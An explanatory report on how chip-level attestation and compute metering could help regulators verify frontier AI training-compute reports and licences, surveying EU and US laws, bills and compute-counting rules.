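# Hardware Features Needed for Domestic Licensing and Reporting of Frontier AI Training Runs

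## What are training licences and compute reports, and what could chips add?

Compute reports and training licences are two legal tools for overseeing the most powerful AI models while developers are still building them. A reporting rule requires a developer to tell a regulator how much computation it used to train a model, while a licensing rule requires it to get the government's permission before training starts. Both rules usually apply only above a set amount of computation, and at present the developer supplies the figure for the amount used. Several groups of researchers have proposed that the chips used for training could produce evidence of this amount, as signed records that the company running the chips cannot easily forge.

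Suppose a developer tells its national regulator that training its new model took 6.9 × 10^25 arithmetic operations. That is about 30 per cent below the 10^26 threshold above which the country's law imposes further requirements, and the developer saves money by staying below it. Nobody from the regulator has seen the computers, so today it would mostly have to take the figure on trust. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) compared EU, US and UK approaches and found that all three rely on figures that developers report themselves. None has an independent technical way to confirm that a figure is right, or that a developer disclosed every run it should have.

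### Training runs, FLOP and thresholds

An AI model consists largely of a long list of numbers, called weights. A training run is the computation that sets or changes those weights, from the first step to the finished model. For a large model, it occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Training compute is the total number of operations in the run, counted in FLOP. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part. Training compute is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers give in operations per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has covered and the chip's rating to the car's speed.

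The developer calculates its figure this way. If one chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, 20,000 chips running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) perform about 6.9 × 10^25 operations.

A compute threshold is the amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 operations, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked by President Trump, used 10^26. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) distinguishes these limits from thresholds for possessing computing infrastructure, which apply however the owner uses it. The US order also had a threshold of this kind, covering clusters with fast enough networking that were capable of more than 10^20 operations per second.

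Regulators care about what a model can do, but nobody can measure that before the model exists, or measure it very well afterwards. Training compute can serve as a proxy because more of it tends to produce a more capable model, and developers cannot cut it much without getting a weaker one. It is also a single number that means roughly the same thing on different hardware. Developers plan their compute in advance, so they know before a run starts whether it will cross a legal threshold, and a law can therefore attach duties to a model that does not exist yet. Large training runs are also expensive. OpenAI's chief executive put the cost of developing GPT-4 at "much more" than $100 million, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms.

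Training compute is only a rough stand-in for danger. DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute compared with a large language model, and a specialised biology model could be dangerous at a similar size. Better algorithms also make a fixed threshold less useful over time, because the same capability takes less compute to reach. The law journal article cites an estimate that, for language models, better algorithms have the same effect as doubling the compute budget every nine months. At that rate, what took 10^26 operations takes about 6 × 10^24 three years later. The article concludes, rightly it seems, that a threshold should work as a filter that triggers a closer look, and that there should be some way of updating it. A chip feature that records a count will therefore remain useful if the law changes, unlike one with 10^26 permanently built in.

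### Reporting a run and getting permission for it

A developer with a duty to report may start a training run when it likes but must tell the regulator before, during or after the run, whereas one that needs a licence must wait for the regulator's approval before starting. A single law can impose both requirements. The proposed US Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have required developers of smaller models to register them in advance and run benchmark tests, and developers of larger models to submit a safety plan and receive a permit before training or deployment.

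Reporting and licensing require different evidence. The regulator can take its time checking a report against records kept during the run. To check compliance with a licence, it needs to know when the run began, whether it was the run approved, and whether it stayed within the approved size. If a developer has permission for 2 × 10^26 operations and carries on to 3 × 10^26, the last 10^26 are unlicensed.

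Proposals for chips divide along similar lines. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes "verification", in which the chip's user makes claims that someone else can check, from "operating licences", which the chip needs in order to work. An operating licence is a signed, usually time-limited piece of data that a chip checks, and is easily confused with a training licence, which is a legal permission. A government could require developers to hold a training licence before they receive the data their chips need, but it could equally well license training runs without any such lock on the hardware.

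### The three claims a regulator needs confirmed

Whatever the law, the regulator's problem comes down to three claims:

- *Accuracy*: the reported amount of compute is right.
- *Authorisation*: where the law required permission, the developer had it, for this run and at this size.
- *Completeness*: the developer left out no large run, and no large part of one.

A developer can satisfy any one of these and fail another. For example, it might report every run accurately but never apply for a licence, or hold a licence but understate the compute a run used. Completeness is the hardest of these claims for hardware to support, as the case above shows.

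Suppose the developer owns 50,000 chips and reports using 20,000 of them. Each of those 20,000 carries a perfect meter, and the readings add up to 6.9 × 10^25 operations, exactly as reported. In the same 100 days, the other 30,000 chips, running at the same speed, could have performed about 1.04 × 10^26 operations, enough to train a second model over the threshold without the regulator knowing. The meters on the first 20,000 chips would not reveal this, because they measure only the work those chips did.

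The undeclared chips might instead have worked on the declared model. That model needs another 3.1 × 10^25 operations to cross the threshold, about 30 per cent of what the 30,000 undeclared chips could do in that time. The total reported for the model would then be too low, even though every meter reading the regulator received was accurate, because the readings cover only the work done by declared chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that a developer using clusters of chips can report selectively unless the regulator understands which devices took part.

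The usual answer is compute accounting. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes how a developer could use it to prove that it trained nothing above a threshold. The developer shows what all of its chips did, that none of this work contributed to a forbidden run, and that the work adds up to the full capacity of its data centres. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) sets the ideal as accounting for 100 per cent of the compute used.

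In the example, the developer's chips could together perform about 1.73 × 10^26 operations in the 100-day period, and the declared run accounts for 6.9 × 10^25 of them. To rule out a hidden contribution large enough to push the declared model over the threshold, the developer would have to show that about 70 per cent of the remaining capacity served customers, ran smaller experiments or sat idle. That would cover only this period, and a hidden run could use unexplained capacity from successive periods.

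An honest developer's report may also differ from the amount of computation its chips performed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25, because they repeated some calculations to save memory. A regulator that treats every gap as a violation will accuse innocent companies, but one that tolerates gaps of that size could let a dishonest company hide that much computation.

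### How a chip can supply evidence

All of this assumes that a reading from a chip is more trustworthy than a figure the developer reports in a letter, even though the developer owns the chip, controls the building and writes most of the software. Attestation is what makes the reading more trustworthy. An attestation is a statement about the chip's state or activity, signed with a key held inside the chip, that an outsider can check.

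The method relies on digital signatures. A signer has a private key and a matching public key. Only the holder of the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature is valid and that nobody has altered the message since. If the private key is stored inside a chip and the chip's owner cannot extract it, the owner cannot forge messages that appear to come from the chip.

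AI chips on sale today already do a version of this. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how it works on NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre AI chip, from experiments, patents and published code. In outline:

1. During manufacture NVIDIA burns a secret key, different for each chip, into microscopic fuses. Nobody can change it later, and only a security processor inside the chip can read it. NVIDIA also signs a certificate identifying the key's holder as a genuine NVIDIA product.
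2. When the chip starts up, it first runs a small program fixed in the silicon. Each stage of the start-up checks NVIDIA's signature on the next piece of firmware, the low-level code that runs the chip, before that piece may run. Engineers call this secure boot.
3. The chip mixes its secret with measurements of the firmware to produce a second key, which it uses for signing reports. The measurements are hashes, short fingerprints that change if the code changes.
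4. On request, the chip produces a report with 64 records, each containing the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting, and signs it.
5. The verifier follows the chain of certificates up to NVIDIA's root certificate, of which it keeps its own copy, and asks an NVIDIA service whether any of them has been revoked. It then checks the signature on the report and compares the hashes with NVIDIA's published reference values. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

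Secure boot matters to a regulator because it makes operation counts harder to falsify. A company can replace ordinary software whenever it likes, including software that counts operations. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) notes that a chip with secure boot runs only firmware that the manufacturer has signed, and that many such chips could also refuse older versions, which may have known vulnerabilities. If the firmware counts operations, a developer that wants a lower count has to break the chip's security or find a flaw in the manufacturer's code.

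The verifier also needs to know that a report is new, since last month's report still has a valid signature this month. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a guide to the equivalent system on AMD's server processors, describes the standard remedy. The verifier sends a random number, the software on the machine requests a signed report that includes it, and the verifier checks that the number in the report matches.

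CNAS notes that similar mechanisms already stop unauthorised apps from installing on an iPhone, let Google check remotely that the chips in its data centres have not been compromised, and catch cheats in multiplayer video games. The technology can also work across several chips. Gu and colleagues could test only a single GPU, but *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a newer generation that also encrypts the links between the GPUs in one system.

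The H100's report identifies firmware and settings but doesn't include the count of operations that the regulator wants. To provide one, O'Gara and colleagues propose adding a meter to the chip that would track clock cycles or some other sign of activity. The chip would generate a key pair, the verifier would receive the public key before any measurement began, and the chip would sign each reading with the private key. Ansari considers attestation built on existing commercial features a near-term prospect, but says on-chip metering still needs research and development.

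### What a valid signature does not prove

A valid signature proves where a report came from, but not that its contents are acceptable or that the code behind it works as intended. Asad and colleagues write of AMD's system that "the measurement itself is identity, not behavior." If software has a hidden back door, the chip will still report its hash correctly, with a valid signature. Similarly, a buggy meter would produce wrong counts with valid signatures. Someone has to examine the metering code, decide that it counts properly and publish the hash of the approved version. AMD's launch measurement also covers only what the machine loads at the start, so it doesn't record a program that arrives later over the network.

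The proof is also reliable only if the manufacturer protects its keys. Asad and colleagues describe how researchers used software alone to extract the secret from which one generation of AMD server processors derives its signing keys. They could have used that secret to forge reports that passed every check. AMD has patched the first step of the attack, but a regulator relying on attestation still places a good deal of trust in a few chip companies.

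Some facts never enter the report. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes that GPU attestation does not establish where a machine physically is. Petrie and colleagues add that a chip cannot detect what people do with the results of a computation. It also cannot determine whether a developer's licence application was truthful.

The main limit is that a signature is evidence only about the chip that produced it, and the 30,000 undeclared chips in the example produce none. The regulator needs a list of the chips a company controls, which has to come from another source, such as sales records, cloud providers' accounts or a visit to the building. A national regulator is fairly well placed to get this list. Petrie and Aarne wrote mainly with rival states in mind, which may have no intermediary they all trust, but they accept that a cloud provider could be the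 intermediary under domestic regulation.

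## What do current laws and bills ask of developers?

No law in force in the EU or the United States requires developers to get permission before starting a training run. Most existing duties apply when a developer releases a model. The EU's AI Act also requires developers to give notice within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold. Bills before the US Congress would add registration, government testing and emergency orders to stop.

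These dates affect how complex a chip's meter must be. The meter can be fairly simple if it only has to give a correct total by release day. It has to do more if the regulator needs to know which day a run passed 10^25 operations, or whether the run began before the developer had a permit.

### Reports due at release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. By the day they release the model, these developers must publish a transparency report that describes its intended uses and restrictions, among other things. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature amended in 2026 to follow California's law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according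 to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The main federal bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), follows this pattern. It also applies above 10^26 operations and requires a public report before or at release. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in the U.S. House in July, with Lori Trahan, a Democrat, among the cosponsors. In its *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act*, Rep. Trahan's office names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets of the bill's clause on state law.

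The FRONTIER Act doesn't require developers to publish their compute totals. The report it requires must cover subjects ranging from the languages a model supports to the results of risk assessments, but training compute isn't one of them. Compute only determines whether the bill applies. The bill forbids knowingly inaccurate statements in the report, but only on the subjects the report must cover, so a false compute figure would apparently not breach that clause.

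A developer does not have to produce a release report for a model it keeps for its own use. The bill partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send the government a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

### Duties that start when a run crosses the threshold

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing that threshold, or of learning that it will. Unlike the American laws, the Act also requires developers to record the compute they used and share those records with the Commission's AI Office on request. Ansari lists further duties for developers of systemic-risk models, including assessing and reducing risks and reporting serious incidents.

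The 20,000 chips in the earlier example together perform about 6.9 × 10^23 operations a day, so the developer's run passes 10^25 operations on the fifteenth day. If the two weeks began then, the notice would be due on the twenty-ninth day, when the run had used about 2 × 10^25. The two weeks should begin earlier, because a developer that has booked 20,000 chips for 100 days knows from the start that it will pass the threshold. A regulator can't easily prove what a company knew, but a running count gives it the latest date on which the two weeks can have begun.

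A year-end total would not do this. Suppose the same chips start a longer run on 1 November. By 31 December they have performed about 4.2 × 10^25 operations, well below the American threshold of 10^26. They cross it in late March, nine months before the next annual figure is due. That figure would also omit the operations from November and December, unless someone added up this model's operations across both years.

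How often the chips must report depends on the size of the cluster. The 20,000 chips would perform about 4.8 × 10^24 operations between weekly readings, so those readings would place the crossing to within 5 per cent of the American threshold of 10^26 operations. A cluster of 200,000 faster chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations per second, would reach the threshold in under six days, so an entire run could fit between two weekly readings.

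The FRONTIER Act also has a duty of this type but gives developers more time. A "large frontier developer" would have to register with the Department of Commerce within 90 days of first qualifying as one, or within a year of the Act becoming law if that is later. To qualify, a company must have trained or started training a model above the threshold. Over the preceding 36 months, it must also have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The bill applies these revenue and spending tests on the first day of each month.

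The wording does not make fully clear when the compute condition is met. A company that starts a run planned for 2 × 10^26 operations has arguably "initiated the training of" a frontier model on the first day. A company that plans a run of 9 × 10^25 operations and then decides to continue becomes covered only later, on a date that has to be determined by counting operations. The bill also includes later fine-tuning in the total, so a model might pass the threshold months after its main run ended.

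Under the bill, developers register as companies and don't have to list their training runs. A developer gives its name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and renews the filing every year. Once registered, it could start a second run above the threshold without telling anyone until release, apart from whatever it discloses in its internal-use summaries. The EU requires notice for each model, so a count of individual runs would be more useful to a European regulator.

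### Notice before training

US Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, required earlier reporting. Until it was revoked in January 2025, companies had to tell the government about both ongoing and planned training of models above its threshold. Ansari argues that the order showed such reporting to be administratively workable, although nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate and complete if a company had a reason to hide something.

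A chip can't confirm a developer's plans, but it could record when a run started, and the regulator could compare that date with the date of the notice. This requires a reliable timestamp and some link to the run, which an operation count alone doesn't provide.

### Permission to train and permission to release

Support for licensing has declined. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing powerful models, but finds that an emerging consensus now centres on published safety frameworks. The 2024 proposal for a Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act, which included training permits, remains the clearest American model of a training licence.

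The current bill closest to licensing training runs comes from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported its release in September. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would ban superintelligent AI outright and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules and review procedures in place. Those rules would determine whether developers then need a permit for each run.

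The summary defines superintelligence by capability, such as matching or exceeding human performance across a broad range of tasks, and gives no compute threshold. The government therefore couldn't tell from operation counts alone whether a run was forbidden. To use those counts during the pause, it would first have to decide how much compute makes a system "advanced".

Other proposals restrict the release of AI systems but not their training. The most developed is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill from Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and bar developers from deploying these systems unless they take part. Developers who violate the ban would be fined at least $1 million a day.

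This is weaker than a release licence because the bill doesn't say that the model must pass. The developer must participate and hand over what the department requests, which may include the model's weights. The ban also wouldn't stop a company from using an untested model itself, because "deployment" means giving access to people outside the developer's custody. The duty to participate starts earlier than the ban, since the bill covers anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run".

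A Senate draft would go further by letting the government block models it considers unsafe, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). For now, the White House has only a voluntary process for federal reviews of new frontier models, which President Trump set up in an order signed around the start of June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute also tests models before release by agreement with their developers.

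Release controls require less of the hardware than training licences do. The regulator needs to know by release day whether the model exceeded the threshold, and it can work that out after training has finished. Under a training licence, finding out then would be too late to prevent the violation.

### Orders to stop

Several bills would let the government intervene after a developer has started work on a model. According to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, renewable only on a new finding.

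The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, and would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to do so. Rep. Ted Lieu's office describes a switch that the developer operates, and its summary does not call for a lock in the chip (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The office also says that the Commerce Department had already used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, so the government has some power of this kind, though an awkward one, without a new statute.

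To check that a developer has obeyed an order to suspend training, a regulator needs recent readings. A signed total from the end of last month would not show whether training is still running. The readings would also have to cover the developer's other chips, since the developer could copy a half-trained model to a second cluster and continue training there.

Two newer proposals may add duties. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office describes the SAFE AI Act as combining safety frameworks and incident reports with civil penalties and emergency powers (*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Its sponsors released a discussion draft on 2 December, Targeted News Service reported. Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act the next day, presenting it as oversight of the most advanced AI development (also carried by Targeted News Service). Neither announcement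 gives a compute threshold.

### Thresholds, timing and penalties compared

| When the duty falls | Law or bill | Threshold | Penalty | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By release: publish a report | California SB 53 | 10^26 | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| By release: publish a report | New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
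| By release: publish a report | FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Up to $1 million per violation per day | House bill |
| Within two weeks of crossing, or of knowing the model will cross: notify | EU AI Act | 10^25 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force |
| Within 90 days of first qualifying: register | FRONTIER Act | 10^26, plus revenue and spending tests | $10,000 a day | House bill |
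| Before training: notify | Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | None in the order itself | Revoked January 2025 |
| Before training: wait for federal rules | Sanders-Casar bill | Defined by capability | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" for companies | Unveiled September 2026 |
| Before release: join government testing | Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10^26 | At least $1 million a day | Senate bill |
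| On government order: suspend | FRONTIER Act | 10^26 | Up to $10 million per violation per day; wilful violations are crimes | House bill |
| On government order: slow or shut down | AI Kill Switch Act | None in the sponsors' summary | None in the sponsors' summary | House bill |

None of the federal bills has become law. In August a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act was pushing for a September committee vote (Kelley 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). By mid-September none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that don't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

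The thresholds may also change. The European Commission can amend the EU threshold. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise the US threshold but not lower it, with a review at least every two years and 180 days' notice of any change. Not letting officials lower the threshold is odd, given that better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given capability. If officials wanted to cover smaller models, they would need Congress to lower it.

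### Who checks the compute figure?

Ansari found that the EU, US and UK regimes all rely on self-reported compute. Judging by their published terms, the American bills do too, and none requires independent technical proof of the reported figure. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill in the Senate comes closest. It would require the Secretary of Energy to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days of enactment, including proposals for "automated and continuous monitoring of AI hardware usage", but this provision would not require developers to install anything.

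The FRONTIER Act would require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need continuing assessment by a government-licensed organisation. The auditors and assessors would examine how the company manages risk. They would not have to measure compute, although their right to see records and systems would probably let them read a chip's compute meter if there were one.

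These reviewers would visit only companies that the law already covers. A developer that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations but puts the figure at 9 × 10^25 may, if it has no other frontier model, file nothing and hire no auditor. The financial tests don't help much, since a company can meet both and still say it has never trained a frontier model. A regulator that wanted to challenge that claim would need evidence about the chips of a company that had never registered.

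## Which operations count towards a compute threshold?

A chip can count the operations it performs, but a compute threshold applies to the operations that went into one particular model, and the two totals can differ greatly. The chip's count includes operations from abandoned experiments, which most counting rules leave out. The legal total may include operations that the developer's chips never performed, such as those another company used to train the weights the developer started from.

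*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for measuring training compute. Most published estimates cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a broad collection of data. The most detailed official rules are in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). Developers must generally include all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The annex lists exceptions and gives two ways to estimate the total.

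### Two ways to estimate training compute

One method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, and H each chip's peak rate in operations per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve.

The other method starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6PD operations, where P is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data, counting repeats. For each token, the model does one multiplication and one addition per weight to process it, then about four more operations per weight to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 500 billion weights trained on 33 trillion tokens therefore needs about 10^26 operations.

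This formula suits dense transformers, language models of the standard design that use every weight on every token. It omits some computation that grows with text length, but usually not much. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. The comparison comes from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, not the 2024 paper with the same main title.

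The hardware formula gives the cluster size implied by a threshold of 10^26 operations. An H100 can perform at most about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. At 40 per cent utilisation it sustains about 4 × 10^14 per second, so 10^26 operations take 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or roughly 2.9 million chip-days. The table repeats the calculation for NVIDIA's B200, a chip from the Blackwell generation in use in 2026, with rounded peak rates.

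| Chip and number format | Peak operations per second | Chip-days for 10^26 at 40% utilisation | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 9.89 × 10^14 | 2.9 million | 32,500 |
| B200, 16-bit | 2.25 × 10^15 | 1.3 million | 14,300 |
| B200, 8-bit | 4.5 × 10^15 | 640,000 | 7,100 |

For the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, the figures in the last two columns fall by a factor of ten. About 700 B200s using 8-bit arithmetic would reach that threshold in 90 days.

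Utilisation is the weak point of the hardware method. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20 to 60 per cent. Over 90 days, the 32,500 H100s in the table would perform 5 × 10^25 operations at 20 per cent utilisation and 1.5 × 10^26 at 60 per cent. A regulator that knew the number of chips and the dates, but relied on the developer for the utilisation figure, could not verify whether the run exceeded the American threshold.

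The model-based method may not be much of a check on the hardware estimate. Engineers commonly calculate utilisation by comparing the tokens a cluster processes per second with the most it could process, given the model's size. A hardware estimate that uses this figure already depends on the model's size and token count, so the two estimates will agree almost automatically, even if the token count is false. An operation count from the chips would be a more independent check.

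### How much error is allowed?

The Commission accepts any estimation method as long as the developer documents its assumptions and believes the result is accurate to within 30 per cent of the figure it reports. Under this rule, a company could honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25 to train, which is over the EU threshold.

Erben and colleagues propose that developers report both estimates and use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. Across 23 models with enough published detail, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. In the earlier example, if the hardware method gave 6.9 × 10^25 and the model-based method gave 40 per cent more, the mean would be about 8.2 × 10^25.

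A chip meter with a 5 per cent error would be good enough for any of these rules. Deciding which metered operations count towards the model's total is much harder, and can change that total by more than the permitted error.

### From a chip's count to the legal total

Suppose a developer's chips perform 1.5 × 10^26 operations during one project. The amounts below are invented, and the last column applies the Commission's rules.

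| Work the chips did | Operations performed | Operations that count |
|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run, without repeated calculations | 7.0 × 10^25 | 7.0 × 10^25 |
| Calculations repeated to save memory | 2.0 × 10^25 | 0 |
| Abandoned runs and experiments | 2.5 × 10^25 | 0 |
| Generating private training data | 1.0 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.5 × 10^25 |
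| Training a separate model to score answers | 0.5 × 10^25 | 0 |
| Evaluations | 0.5 × 10^25 | 0 |
| Total | 1.5 × 10^26 | 9.5 × 10^25 |

If a law with a 10^26 threshold used these rules, the developer would fall just below it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes rules that would put the same project well above the threshold. They would count all the compute a project uses, except what went into existing, openly available resources and activities done only to reduce risks to society. Even if the evaluations in the table qualified for the second exception, the total would be 1.45 × 10^26.

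Their rule is easier to meter because it stays closer to what the chips did, but the exception for safety work would be difficult to apply. Erben and colleagues advise against excluding safety training because it is often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable. A chip performs the same arithmetic in both cases, so the regulator would have to rely on the developer's description of the training's purpose.

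### Precision, sparsity and repeated calculations

The Commission counts operations equally at every level of precision (the number of bits used for each number). *Measuring Training Compute*, by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for leading AI developers, does the same. Erben and colleagues agree, because for the same number of operations a model trained with 32-bit numbers performs only marginally better than one trained with 16-bit numbers. But halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, so a meter that inferred operations from running time could be wrong by a factor of two or more unless it accounted for the number format.

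Whether integer operations count is less settled. Executive Order 14110 covered "integer or floating-point operations", whereas the EU threshold mentions only floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer that trained entirely with integers could argue that the EU threshold did not apply. The Frontier Model Forum's rule would close this gap by treating all numerical operations alike.

Some experimental models go further and replace most multiplications with additions on one-bit weights. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the model-based formula could then fall to as little as 0.16. But they get 0.16 by dividing 6 by an estimated energy saving, so it doesn't measure how many operations the chip performs. They also advise counting the operations actually performed, which is a better approach.

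Sparsity means leaving some weights out of a calculation. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, and Erben and colleagues count only the active weights. A model with a trillion weights that uses 50 billion per token has the same training compute as a dense model with 50 billion, given the same data. Another kind of sparsity sets half the weights in each small group to zero, which lets suitable chips skip work. Erben and colleagues leave out these zeros too, but Casper and colleagues would count multiplications by zero if the hardware performed them. A chip's counter would also include those multiplications unless it was corrected.

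The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude calculations that the chips repeat to save memory, because the extra work doesn't improve the model. Recalculating all of a model's intermediate results once adds about two operations per weight per token, so the chips perform about eight instead of the formula's six. A raw count would overstate the run's compute by a third, and the developer would need to show the regulator how much recomputation it used.

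### Abandoned runs, synthetic data and reinforcement learning

The Commission excludes experiments that improve a model only through what the researchers learned from them. Erben and colleagues and the Frontier Model Forum also exclude discarded versions. This seems fair to developers, but a dishonest one could hide work by calling it an experiment or a discarded version. If a supposedly abandoned run supplied the starting weights for the final model, its operations count under the Commission's rules. The regulator would need to trace the weights to find out whether this happened, because the operation count would be the same either way.

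Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated. If the data is not publicly accessible, the Commission counts the operations used to generate it, including those for samples the developer discarded. These operations can be a large part of the total. Suppose a model generates 100 samples, the developer keeps the best ten, and a model of the same size trains on them once. Generation takes about two operations per weight per token and training takes about six, so generation accounts for about 200 of every 260 operations.

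Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, because developers may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. A company could apparently use this exemption by publishing its synthetic data before training on it, although its competitors would then get the data too. Erben and colleagues would exclude the generation of reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledge that the AI Act's explanatory text lists it among the things to include. If a developer buys its data or generates it through another company's online service, meters on the developer's own chips would not record that computation.

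In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, receives scores, and has its weights adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The attempts may take up most of the computing time. In an extreme case, AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that taught itself to play Go, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only the weight adjustments would miss more than 99 per cent of those operations.

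The Commission's annex doesn't mention reinforcement learning by name, but its general rule would cover both generating the attempts and adjusting the model. Erben and colleagues reach the same result by counting any computation that updates the final weights or produces training material that depends on the model's current state. The Commission excludes training separate models that score the attempts. On the hardware, generating attempts looks much like answering customers' questions, so a meter that recorded only work resembling conventional training would leave out much of a modern model's training compute.

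### Fine-tuning, distillation and merged models

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a smaller, more specialised dataset. If a law ignored it, a developer could train a model to 9 × 10^25 operations, declare it finished and add another 3 × 10^25 as fine-tuning. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, found that the 2023 US order left this loophole open. The EU counts operations cumulatively, which closes it for a developer working on its own model.

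Counting every small adjustment would be a nuisance for regulators, though, and lawmakers have also had to decide when someone who modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result. They have drawn the line in different places:

- Pistillo and Villalobos would include fine-tuning once it adds up to more than 15 per cent of the original training compute. Published scaling data suggest that about 14.4 per cent more compute is the smallest increase with a detectable effect on a model's errors.
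- A US export rule issued in January 2025 used 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25 per cent of the compute behind the most advanced openly released model, whichever was higher, for models built on open ones, according to the National Law Review.
- The Commission's guidelines use a third of the original compute as an indication that a company modifying someone else's model has become its provider. If the company can't find out the original figure and the model is above the EU threshold, it uses a third of the threshold instead, as Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains.

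The 15 per cent cutoff already seems outdated as a way to spare developers paperwork. Pistillo and Villalobos noted that fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training, but Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about 20 per cent for all the training after pre-training of DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025.

Distillation creates a bigger loophole. A developer trains a large "teacher" model and then trains a smaller "student" on its outputs. The student can be much more capable than its training compute suggests. The Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher from the student's total, although it would normally count the compute used to generate the teacher's outputs, because they are private synthetic data. A developer could train a teacher with 3 × 10^26 operations, keep it in-house and release a student trained with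 3 × 10^25. American rules that apply only on release would miss both models, but a duty to report training runs would still cover the teacher.

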